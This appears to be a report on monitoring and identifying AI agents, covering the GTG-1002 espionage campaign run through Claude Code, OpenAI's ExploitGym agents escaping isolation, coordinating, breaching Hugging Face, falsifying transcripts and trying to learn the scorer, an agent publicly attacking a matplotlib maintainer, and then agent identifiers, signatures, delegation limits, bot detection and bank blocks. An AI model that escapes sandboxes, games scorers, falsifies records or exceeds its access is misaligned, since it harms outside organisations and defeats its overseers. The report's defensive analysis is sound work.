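In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

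The operators misrepresented the purpose of the work to Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually led to its detection. This suggests that the pattern across many requests exposed the group after checks on individual requests had failed to stop it. The same campaign would have been harder to recognise through an API, where the provider has trouble linking requests into sessions.

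Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. It made the campaign public on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. Anthropic did not say when the group first acted, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the campaign ran unnoticed or judge whether monitoring caught it in time.

The attacks moved quickly, so the time before an account is closed matters. In one sequence, Claude went from scanning a target to exploring its internal systems in one to four hours, with two to ten minutes of human work. In another, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database. Leaving an account open for one more day allows several such runs. There is also evidence that the group handed other teams its access to some targets, and banning the group from Claude would not have ended that access.

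Monitoring was not the only reason so few intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A more reliable model might have done more damage before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and begun work on earlier detection. A substitute for testing has to lead to improvements like these, but here they came only after real organisations had been attacked.

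### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The second incident happened in July 2026 during an internal test at OpenAI and involved no customer. Agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained and was running on its own research systems. The test, ExploitGym, measured whether the agents could exploit security flaws in software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers.

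Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and agents working on these began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but all of them could reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and they used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

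OpenAI's technical report supplies most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Agents' actions | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Leave the first message for other agents in Artifactory | |
| 26 May | Reach the internet through Artifactory | Around this date, an OpenAI team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator access to Artifactory | A security alert leads responders to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
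| 4–7 July | Overload Artifactory until it fails | OpenAI finds the compromise on 5 July, rebuilds the system and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reach the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19 July | Take over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
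| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

The alert of 19 July came more than eight days after the agents first stole data from a Hugging Face production system. It concerned activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the actions that led to the break-in. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the public. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of an underlying machine.

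Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the affair as a failure to act on several warnings, and the dates support this. In June, the responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but OpenAI writes that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not see its significance. The repairs closed the routes OpenAI knew about, but the agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt system's launch. Better observation alone would not have prevented this, because someone also had to recognise what the June alert meant and have the authority to stop the test.

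OpenAI and Hugging Face had each been investigating part of the same attack, and they could attribute it only by comparing their records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

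OpenAI now runs more monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim already knowing how the incident unfolded, and METR did not examine OpenAI's detection process or check the claims in its report. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because staff are now expected to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If most of these alerts were false, researchers would have a strong reason to raise the alert threshold.

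Customers' agents would have had protections that the agents in the test lacked. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, Codex's standard instructions and scaffold reduced attempts to compromise systems outside the task by more than 99%, and auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Most of these protections are part of OpenAI's own product. If an operator ran the same model in a third-party framework, OpenAI's classifiers could still check its requests, but the operator would have to supply the other safeguards.

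Users and agents can also evade monitors or try to falsify the records investigators rely on. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. The volume of transcripts also made the investigation difficult. The three outside investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 of API credits.

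### The privacy objection

An agent's prompts can contain far more private material than a typical chat. To handle one invoice, the personal assistant may load messages from its owner's doctor, employer and friends, who, unlike the owner, have not agreed to the provider's terms. Chan and colleagues accept that measures for observing agents raise privacy concerns and may concentrate power. A few companies that can read the work of millions of agents would learn a lot about their customers, some of whom are their competitors.

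False alarms strengthen the privacy objection. In the example of 10 million sessions, investigators who used only the first classifier would open about 10,000 harmless sessions to find 90 harmful ones. With the second stage, they would open about 100. Privacy and efficiency therefore favour more automatic screening before a person reads anything, if the provider accepts more missed cases. Some customers will object to the screening itself, because they have to trust what the provider says about who can see the text.

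A provider can learn how people use agents without reading individual sessions, as Anthropic did in its February study. But stopping GTG-1002 required investigators to identify particular accounts and reconstruct what they had done. A provider that kept only group totals would know that some customers were scanning networks, but not which ones.

Chan and colleagues also point out that people already accept oversight when they delegate work. Employers supervise staff, and shareholders have company accounts audited. An agent that can spend money or sign contracts seems to call for something similar. But the comparison supports supervision by the agent's owner better than supervision by the model provider. An employer who checks an accountant's work does not show the books to the university that trained the accountant. The case for monitoring by the provider rests on harm to outsiders, such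 as the organisations that GTG-1002 attacked, which the agent's owner may have no wish to protect.

It is harder to decide what to store than what to screen. Chan and colleagues note that, to protect privacy, an operator may choose not to keep inputs, but investigators then have nothing to search when harm comes to light later. Keeping flagged sessions longer than others would preserve some evidence, mostly of misuse that the classifiers already recognise. To investigate unforeseen failures, the provider would need to keep a sample of ordinary traffic, including the doctor's messages. Customers who find that unacceptable can move to a provider that stores nothing or run an open-weight model at home.

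## Identifiers for AI agents

When the owner of the invoice assistant runs an open-weight model at home, no model provider can monitor it, and the bank cannot tell that software sent the payment order. An agent identifier in the request would give the bank that information no matter who runs the model.

### Three separate claims

An identifier can support three claims: that an agent is acting, that it is a particular instance of a particular system, and that it acts for a particular person with particular authority. If a bank knew that software had sent a payment order, it could ask the account owner to confirm. If it knew which assistant had sent the order, it could block that assistant after a complaint without blocking others. If it knew what the owner had authorised, it could refuse anything beyond that. An identifier can support one of these claims without supporting the others. The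 owner's password shows authority but not that software is using it, and a label reading "AI agent" doesn't show whose agent it is.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance roughly as one user's chat session. It suggests an identifier with two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the session. A reloaded conversation would keep its identifier, because past incidents may help explain the instance's behaviour. A fine-tuned model would get a new shared part.

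This working definition leaves out memory, which an assistant like OpenClaw shares across its sessions. If the bank blocked one session's identifier, the next session could load the same false account number and try again. The bank would do better to block the whole installation, including its memory.

The identifiers that websites already use do not identify an individual instance of an AI agent. An API key identifies a customer to only one service. Several people can share an IP address. Browsers and bots name their software in a User-Agent header, but anyone can copy another program's header.

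### The matplotlib dispute

In February 2026, an agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, who could see that it was an agent but not whose it was. According to Willison (2026), a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed it. The project required contributions to come from people. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him. In text reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, the agent accuses him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom".

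The account's profile presented an AI persona called MJ Rathbun, as Mossdorf reported in *WTF*, and Willison concluded that it ran on OpenClaw. But Shambaugh could only describe it as an agent "of unknown ownership". The operator came forward, according to the title of a later post by Shambaugh listed in the AI Incident Database.

GitHub could have blocked the account by name, so two of the three claims were at least partly settled, and only the link to a responsible person was missing. If the agent used an outside model, the model provider would have received the requests the agent made to draft the post, but a GitHub account name does not show which customer's API key was used.

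### What an agent card contains

An agent card is a file that describes an agent to the parties it deals with. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, proposes a machine-readable card that would contain the agent's identity, purpose, expected rate of requests and cryptographic keys.

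Chan and colleagues would add links to the agent's system card (the developer's published description of the system and its tests), a database of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created the agent or that it created. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also propose certificates, in which an auditor or another party vouches for a property of the agent.

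If a start-up runs the invoice assistant for its customers, the card might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Whose word the bank relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The start-up's name | Start-up |
| Purpose | Paying supplier invoices | Start-up |
| Expected rate | At most ten requests a minute | Start-up |
| Public key | The key that checks the assistant's signatures | Start-up |
| System card | Description of the model and its tests | Developer |
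| Past incidents | Two payments to false suppliers | Whoever maintains the database |
| Related agents | A sub-agent that reads attachments | Start-up |
| Certificate | The owner approves every payment | Auditor |

The start-up supplies much of this information about itself, and even a careful company can let a card go out of date. Chan and colleagues report that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.

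Auditors do not always solve the problem. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. Edelman's 2009 study, which they cite, found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. One explanation is that websites with something to hide had the most to gain from being certified.

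### One signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a proposal for identifying automated visitors to websites by digital signature. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May of that year. The current version is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google.

The proposal uses pairs of keys. The private key makes signatures, and anyone can use the matching public key to check them but not to make new ones. Suppose the assistant runs on the start-up's servers and sends a payment order to the bank.

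1. The start-up generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed location on its website. No outside authority issues or approves the key.
2. The start-up's software assembles a short text containing the bank's domain name, the address of the directory, the times of signing and expiry, and a fingerprint of the key. It signs this text with the private key. Three extra headers on the request carry the signature, a list of what it covers and the directory's address.
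3. The bank fetches the directory over an encrypted connection and finds the key that matches the fingerprint. It rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature. The bank then stores a copy of the directory so that it need not fetch the file for every request.
4. If someone steals the private key, the start-up deletes the matching public key from the directory and publishes a new one. The bank rejects the old key once it has refreshed its copy.

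Deleting a key this way is slower than revoking it, and Meunier and Major say they define no revocation mechanism. In their example, a website may keep its copy of the directory for one day. If the start-up deletes a stolen key at noon, a bank that fetched the directory at 11:59 could accept the thief's signatures until 11:59 the next day, and the protocol gives the start-up no way to warn the bank sooner. Short expiry times limit the reuse of a copied signature, but a thief who has the private key can sign new requests.

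The bank also has to record which directory each key came from. Otherwise, a thief could publish a key at his own address, sign a payment order with it and name the start-up's directory as the source. The bank would recognise the key from an earlier visit and attribute the order to the start-up.

A minimal signature covers the destination website but not the page or the content of the request. Someone who found a signed payment order in a log could attach its signature to another order with a different account number. The signature would pass the check until it expired, although the thief would also need any login the bank requires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also let agents sign a digest of the content, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. They left the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, but a bank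 would have good reason to require it.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key from the start-up's directory signed the request. If all 2,000 of the start-up's customers share one key, the bank learns which company's software is acting but not whose assistant it is. The start-up could give each assistant its own key and directory, and Meunier and Major recommend this for agents that an operator wants to tell apart. But they advise against tying a key to an individual person, because websites could use it to track that person.

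### Permission to spend €1,000

Web Bot Auth does not cover what an agent's owner has authorised. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials to show this, based on two established systems. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to another, for example by letting a calendar app read their itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login service, called an OpenID provider, that confirms who the user is.

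Suppose the owner wants the assistant to pay ten regular suppliers up to €1,000 in total during October. The owner logs in to an OpenID provider and registers the assistant there. The assistant can then present three tokens, which are digitally signed statements:

- The ID token describes the owner.
- The agent-ID token describes the assistant and can include much of what an agent card would contain.
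- The delegation token refers to the other two and states what the assistant may do. The owner signs it, and it can include an expiry date and an address where the bank can check whether the owner has withdrawn it.

When the assistant orders a €400 payment, the bank checks the signatures and confirms that the delegation token refers to this owner and this assistant. It also checks the date, the supplier's account number and the remaining allowance. After a second payment of €450, €150 of the €1,000 allowance is left, so the bank refuses an order for €200. It would refuse the thief's invoice at any amount, because his account is not on the list of ten approved accounts. Without that list, he could take up to €1,000.

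Unlike a test before release, this limit applies whichever of the 30,000 configurations the assistant is in. South and colleagues point out that even a deceived or misaligned model can do only what its permissions allow. The bank can enforce the limit just as well when the agent runs on the owner's machine, where the developer cannot observe the model.

The limit can still fail. If the owner lets the assistant use five payment services that do not share their totals, each might allow €1,000, and the owner could lose €5,000. If the assistant knew the owner's banking password, it could also bypass the limit by logging in as the owner without presenting the token. South and colleagues warn against the related practice of putting credit card details in the prompt and telling the agent to stay within a budget.

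Writing the rules may be harder than enforcing them. South and colleagues consider an owner's instruction such as "Pay the usual suppliers" too ambiguous to serve as the only control. They suggest that a language model translate the instruction into a precise list for the owner to review, but they leave the question of how reliably a model would do this to later work. The bank could instead ask the owner about every doubtful payment, but people who receive too many such requests start approving them without reading them.

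### Why operators might adopt identifiers

An operator gains little from identifying an agent if websites and banks accept its requests anyway. Chan and colleagues argue that demand for identifiers will come from service providers that want to limit abuse, governments that want to investigate fraud, and businesses that want to know which agents they can trust. A service could limit how many requests unidentified agents may send and let identified agents skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Operators would then adopt identifiers to get better access.

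Chan and colleagues add that customers may prefer platforms where a real person is accountable for each agent, just as passengers are more willing to use a ride-hailing service that checks its drivers' identities. They concede that agent identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them, so early adopters take on the burden before they receive much of the benefit.

Encrypted web connections are a precedent for adopting agent identifiers without a mandate. No central body forced websites to use encryption, but browsers warned users about sites without it, and a free service called Let's Encrypt automated the necessary certificates. The comparison is imperfect because a browser can always detect an unencrypted connection, whereas a website often cannot tell that a visitor is an agent. If websites treat declared agents worse than people, an operator may do better not to declare its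 agents.

Adoption of identifiers was low at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers. Most of the agents did not disclose by default that they were AI. The index's *Further Details* reports that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Browser agents often ignored robots.txt, a file in which a website states which bots may visit, and some products were designed to get past anti-bot systems. Their developers argued that the agents were acting on behalf of users.

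The figure of one agent in 30 probably understates adoption where it matters most, because 13 of the 30 were business workflow tools, which may have little need to identify themselves to outside websites. The researchers also did not test the agents. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that they found no public information for 198 of 1,350 entries, mostly in the categories for safety and interaction with other systems. But a company could hardly keep its use of Web Bot Auth secret, because websites need the company's public directory to check the signatures.

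Some websites have a way to reward agents that sign their requests. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduces a category of "signed agents" for agents that act for individual users. An agent qualifies if the platform it runs on signs its requests and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. This resembles the exchange that Chan and colleagues predicted. However, Cloudflare has an interest in the outcome because it sells tools for managing bots and helped to write the proposal.

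The technical standard is unfinished. Meunier and Major's proposal appeared as a draft of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group on 1 September 2026, more than 15 months after the first versions. The draft is intended to become a standard, but the IETF can still change or replace it. It also leaves delegation, including chains of agents acting for one another, to separate documents, so the €1,000 limit would need another specification, such as the extension of OpenID Connect that South and colleagues propose.

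The incentive argument is more convincing for banks than for the open web. A bank already requires a login and can refuse a transaction without proper credentials. A news website that refuses unsigned visitors would lose most of its readers. In 2024, Chan and colleagues themselves recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They thought services should still admit agents without identifiers.

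Strict requirements could also exclude people who run their own agents, or force them to use a large company's service. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt that would automatically issue identifiers for self-run agents. Web Bot Auth already lets anyone with a web address publish a key, so a home user would not need a developer's permission. But a criminal could do the same, and abandon the address after each fraud. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

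### What a valid identifier cannot show

Suppose the owner believes the thief's email and adds the false account to the list of approved suppliers. The assistant orders a payment of €800. Its signature is valid, the tokens match the owner and the assistant, and the amount is within the limit. The bank would correctly identify who is acting and with what authority, but the payment would still go to the thief.

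A signature does not identify the model behind the agent either. The card might list Claude as the assistant's model even though the start-up has switched to an open-weight model to save money. The key and signatures would look the same as before, because the signature covers the request, not the computation that produced it. A model provider could sign its model's replies, and Chan and colleagues discuss existing methods for attaching an identifier to a piece of content. But the scaffold turns a reply into a payment order in the bank's format, so the bank would still need a way to confirm that the order matched the reply.

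An identifier also does not show that an agent will behave safely. The assistant's key stays the same as its memory changes, so a certificate based on last month's tests would describe the assistant as it was then. Retesting the agent before each transaction would help, but would bring back the coverage problem that identifiers were supposed to ease.

A website can infer even less from a missing signature. Suppose agents make 100,000 of a website's million visits and sign 30% of them. Agents would then account for 70,000 of the 970,000 unsigned visits, or about 7%. The website would misclassify those 70,000 visits if it assumed that all unsigned visitors were human, and the other 900,000 if it assumed that they were all agents. To find the unsigned agents, it needs other methods, such as checking how visitors behave.

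### Stolen keys and sub-agents

If a thief steals the start-up's private key, the bank's records will point to the start-up. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on identifiers could accuse innocent users, who may lack the expertise to defend themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence. An operator might also lend an identifier to someone else, though the borrower could damage its reputation.

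Agents may be especially likely to leak private keys, because they read messages from strangers and can run commands. If an agent's key is stored on the same disk as its memory files, someone might trick the agent by email into sending them the key. An operator can prevent this by keeping the key in a separate program that signs requests for the agent, but someone who deceived the agent could still get it to request a signature for a harmful action.

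Sub-agents make attribution harder. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent creates several sub-agents, possibly through different companies, to make fraudulent phone calls. If each sub-agent's identifier includes a link to the original agent, investigators can trace separate calls to the same user. They cannot do this if one company does not issue identifiers, or if the user copies the instructions into a new session by hand. A user who runs the agents without these companies could omit the links, unless the telephone company refused calls from agents without identifiers.

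Web Bot Auth can record part of such a chain. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, an agent uses a browser running on another company's computers. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds a second signature that also covers the agent's. The website can verify that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

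Sub-agents can also make a spending limit ineffective. Suppose the assistant gives three sub-agents copies of its €1,000 delegation token. If the bank keeps a separate total for each sub-agent, they could spend €3,000 between them. To enforce the limit, the bank would have to count every payment against the owner's original token, which is possible only if each sub-agent's credential can be traced to that token.

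### The privacy cost

An identifier that helps a bank trace fraud can also help companies track people. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, which are used to track people across websites. A long-running assistant could reveal its owner's suppliers, travel plans and health concerns, even if its identifier omits the owner's name. Advertisers could then try to influence the assistant's purchases. Chan and colleagues add that criminals could use leaked records to find valuable agents and the websites they visit often, then plant deceptive instructions on those sites.

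Meunier and Major recommend changing keys to reduce tracking, but in their protocol websites recognise an agent by the address of its key directory, which stays the same when the key changes. A start-up with 2,000 customers can use one address for all of them, so the address doesn't distinguish one customer from another. If someone runs a single assistant at home and publishes its key on a personal website, nobody else uses that address, and any two websites that compare records could recognise the assistant. Operators who avoid large providers for the sake of privacy could therefore give up more of it by signing requests.

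South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, a standard format for signed claims that can let a person reveal only the necessary facts. For example, an owner could prove that a bank had checked their identity without giving their name. Chan and colleagues discuss another option, a trusted intermediary that holds the operator's name and reveals it only under agreed conditions. If GitHub had required agents to register with such an intermediary, Shambaugh could have complained to it in the matplotlib dispute without GitHub having to publish the operator's name. However, the intermediary would hold a list connecting agents to their owners, which thieves could steal or governments could demand.

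## Checks by websites, tool providers and cloud companies

An agent that no developer can observe may still need other companies' services. The assistant needs a bank to pay the false invoice, even if its model and memory are on a machine in the owner's home. The bank can refuse the order, whoever trained the model. Operators who run many agents also need many computers, which they often rent from a cloud company.

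Service providers sometimes notice harm before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Criminals' agents also have to reach their targets. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations. The agents took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of the organisations.

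A service provider sees only a small part of an agent's work. The bank receives the payment order but not the thief's email or the assistant's notes. But unlike the developer, the bank controls whether the payment goes through.

### From open access to refusal

The simplest policy is to admit agents on the same terms as people. The service then does not need to know who is acting, and it stops only what its ordinary checks would stop. A bank that compares the supplier's name with the name on the receiving account might still catch the false invoice.

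A service can also admit agents but give them fewer powers than their owners have. In August 2026, the German bank Scalable Capital opened its platform to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to Hong, customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes "agent channels", which separate agents' traffic from other traffic on a service. In an emergency, a bank could close its agent channel without locking out human customers.

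A rate limit caps how often a visitor can do something. The service has to know which requests belong together, for example because they come from the same account, but it does not need to know whether software sent them. A limit of 20 payments a day would reduce the damage from an assistant that started paying every old invoice in a mailbox again, but it would not stop an assistant from making one payment to a thief. It also works poorly against an operator with many accounts, since 1,000 agents with one account each could make 20,000 payments a day without exceeding the limit.

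Instead of setting a limit, some websites use proof of work, which requires a visitor's computer to solve a small calculation before the page opens. This takes little computing power for a single visit but a lot for a bot that makes millions of visits. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested six web agents against common defences on websites built for the study. Proof of work blocked simple programs that download pages without a browser, but all six agents passed it.

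A service that requires agents to identify themselves must check their signatures or tokens, and it must also recognise agents that present none, which is harder. The requirement lets a bank apply the owner's spending limit or block one assistant after a complaint, but it has no effect on an agent that the bank mistakes for a person. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studied seven browsing agents and lists four of them as examples of agents that do not take part in Web Bot Auth. Meta is developing another scheme, Poppy, with the customer service company Sierra. Hong reports that it is meant to show companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

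A service can also ask visitors to prove they are human, for example with a CAPTCHA. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, three of the six agents solved a CAPTCHA that the other three failed. Combining several defences stopped most of the automated tools, but Fayolle and colleagues warn that a series of CAPTCHAs can make a website much harder for legitimate visitors to use.

Proof of personhood replaces the puzzle with a credential. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received one. The holder can then use cryptography to show a website that the credential is valid without giving a name. The website has to trust the issuer, but it can then stop Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as thousands. Chan and colleagues mention online voting as a system such attacks could undermine.

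However, the credential does not show that a person is using the account. The owner could open an account with it and then hand the account to the assistant. Chan and colleagues suggest using the credential instead to show only that a real person is responsible for the agent. A bank would gain little from this, because it already checks its customers' identities. GitHub could have used such credentials to limit the operator in the matplotlib dispute to one account, but the agent could still have written its blog post.

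The strictest policy is to block agents, but this stops useful agents along with harmful ones, and a company can block only the agents it recognises. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its marketplace in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*, Amazon said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that Delta and Yelp have also blocked agents.

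### Detecting undeclared agents

A website can use several kinds of data to look for undeclared agents. The network address shows where a request comes from, and the browser reveals details such as its version, screen size and fonts. A script on the page can also record the time between keystrokes, how the visitor scrolls and the path of the mouse pointer. A classifier trained on labelled visits then estimates from this behaviour whether the visitor is a person or an agent.

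To test this, Wang and colleagues built an imitation website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Each of seven agents made 1,000 visits, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. The students typed more slowly and less evenly than the agents. They also moved the pointer continuously between clicks, which none of the agents did.

Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They report its F1 score, which is 1 when every visit is assigned correctly and falls when the classifier misses members of a group or puts others in it. The classifier scored 0.9994 using behaviour alone but 0.82 using browser details alone, partly because three of the agents could look identical in those details on the same computer.

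Using behaviour alone, the classifier did much worse on tasks it was not trained on. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task left out. Adding browser details brought the score back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. These scores also count cases where the classifier confused one agent with another, so they do not show how many students it mistook for agents. A real website would face further problems because its visitors would include agents that were not in the training data and people who are not undergraduates.

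The classifier also needs time. When it used behaviour alone, its accuracy levelled off after about three minutes, and most of the agents had finished their tasks by then. If a bank waited that long, the assistant might already have ordered the payment. Adding browser details shortened the wait to about one minute.

Fayolle and colleagues used only technical data from a single visit, not behaviour. Their classifier identified the source correctly 59.6% of the time from the network address alone and 99.3% of the time from all the data together. The 99.3% figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because all the human visits came from two Linux machines, on which the researchers also ran the local agents. Some of the agents had features advertised as helping them avoid detection, but these features often made the agents easier to detect.

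Agents that ran in the cloud were easier to identify than local agents, which use a browser on the owner's computer and share the owner's network address and much of the owner's browser setup. Both agents that passed every defence in the test were local. A local agent may still send its prompts to a model provider, but a website has information only about the browser, so an agent whose model also ran at home would look much the same. Developers cannot observe agents whose models run at home, and these agents are therefore likely to be among the hardest for websites to detect.

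An agent that can be identified in a laboratory may still get past the tools that websites use. Wang and colleagues turned on two free controls from Cloudflare and sent their seven agents to the site again. Six completed the tasks, and the controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The controls may work better against crawlers that collect text for training, and the test did not cover Cloudflare's paid products.

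Even a very accurate detector would inconvenience many people. Suppose a bank receives 10 million logins a day, of which 1% come from agents, and its detector misclassifies 0.7% of agents and 0.7% of people. It would flag 99,300 agents and 69,300 people, so about 41% of the flagged logins would be human. If the bank refused every flagged login, it would lock out tens of thousands of customers every day.

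Asking the customer is a milder response. American Banker describes a product from the fraud-detection company BioCatch that looks for signs of an agent during a banking session and messages the customer to ask whether they authorised it. Answering a mistaken flag takes the customer a few seconds. The check would catch a thief using an agent with a stolen password. But the owner of the invoice assistant would say yes, because they did tell it to deal with the invoice.

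### The banks' blocks of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents into customers' accounts. Other institutions set out their positions over the following week. The table is based on the summary in National Law Review.

| Institution | Treatment of outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in with a customer's credentials | Share balances and other data, read-only, through approved providers |
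| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money | Use the firm's own assistant; Schwab is developing connections that let outside agents read data |
| Citigroup | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions | Share limited data, read-only, through certain approved providers |
| Wells Fargo | Permits agents, but reserves the right to limit them | Use an agent at their own risk, under terms that take effect on 24 November |

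In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 22 October that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents and that Bank of America was restricting them. Her sources said that banks had detected agents inside customers' accounts, usually let in by customers who had handed over their passwords. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

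There is little evidence of harm. Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms. Schwab, one of the largest brokers in the United States, blocks only 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move money each week, according to National Law Review. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity Axios described. The banks seem to have acted mainly because of what agents might do once millions of people use them.

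Accounts of what the banks can detect also differ. National Law Review writes that a bank's systems cannot tell an agent with the customer's password from the customer. A banking industry source quoted by Gulf News said that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents. Both could be partly right, since a bank may recognise software from its behaviour even if the login looks like the customer's. But a bank that recognises the software doesn't thereby know what the customer asked it to do, and Mills reports that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity.

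Read-only access lets the banks avoid much of this problem. The customer authorises a company such as Plaid to fetch account data, and the agent reads the data from that company. The assistant could check whether an earlier invoice had been paid, but it could not pay the new one. The bank can therefore prevent the assistant from making the false payment without assessing its model, memory or instructions. The owner could still make the payment on the assistant's advice, and the assistant could still send the account data to a stranger.

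Besides security, the banks had a financial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move a customer's savings to whichever account paid the most. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move money from accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives yielding 3.3% to 5%, according to National Law Review. One estimate put the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year. The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026) reports that JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which moves customers' money to earn more interest. Even if the security concerns are real, the blocks can also protect the banks from competition.

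### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Suppose a bank lets the assistant log in, and the assistant pays the thief €800. The owner did not want the payment, but gave the assistant the password and told it to deal with the invoice. The bank followed an order from a valid login. Whether the owner or the bank bears the loss may depend on whether the law treats the payment as authorised.

Some banks are trying to make customers responsible by contract for what agents do. Under Wells Fargo's new terms, the customer is treated as having authorised every transaction an agent initiates, and the bank has no duty to monitor agents. Under JPMorgan's updated agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. JPMorgan would block the agents it recognises, and customers would be responsible for any it misses.

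IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America is limiting AI agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments the agents authorise. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said it was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises any money leaving an account.

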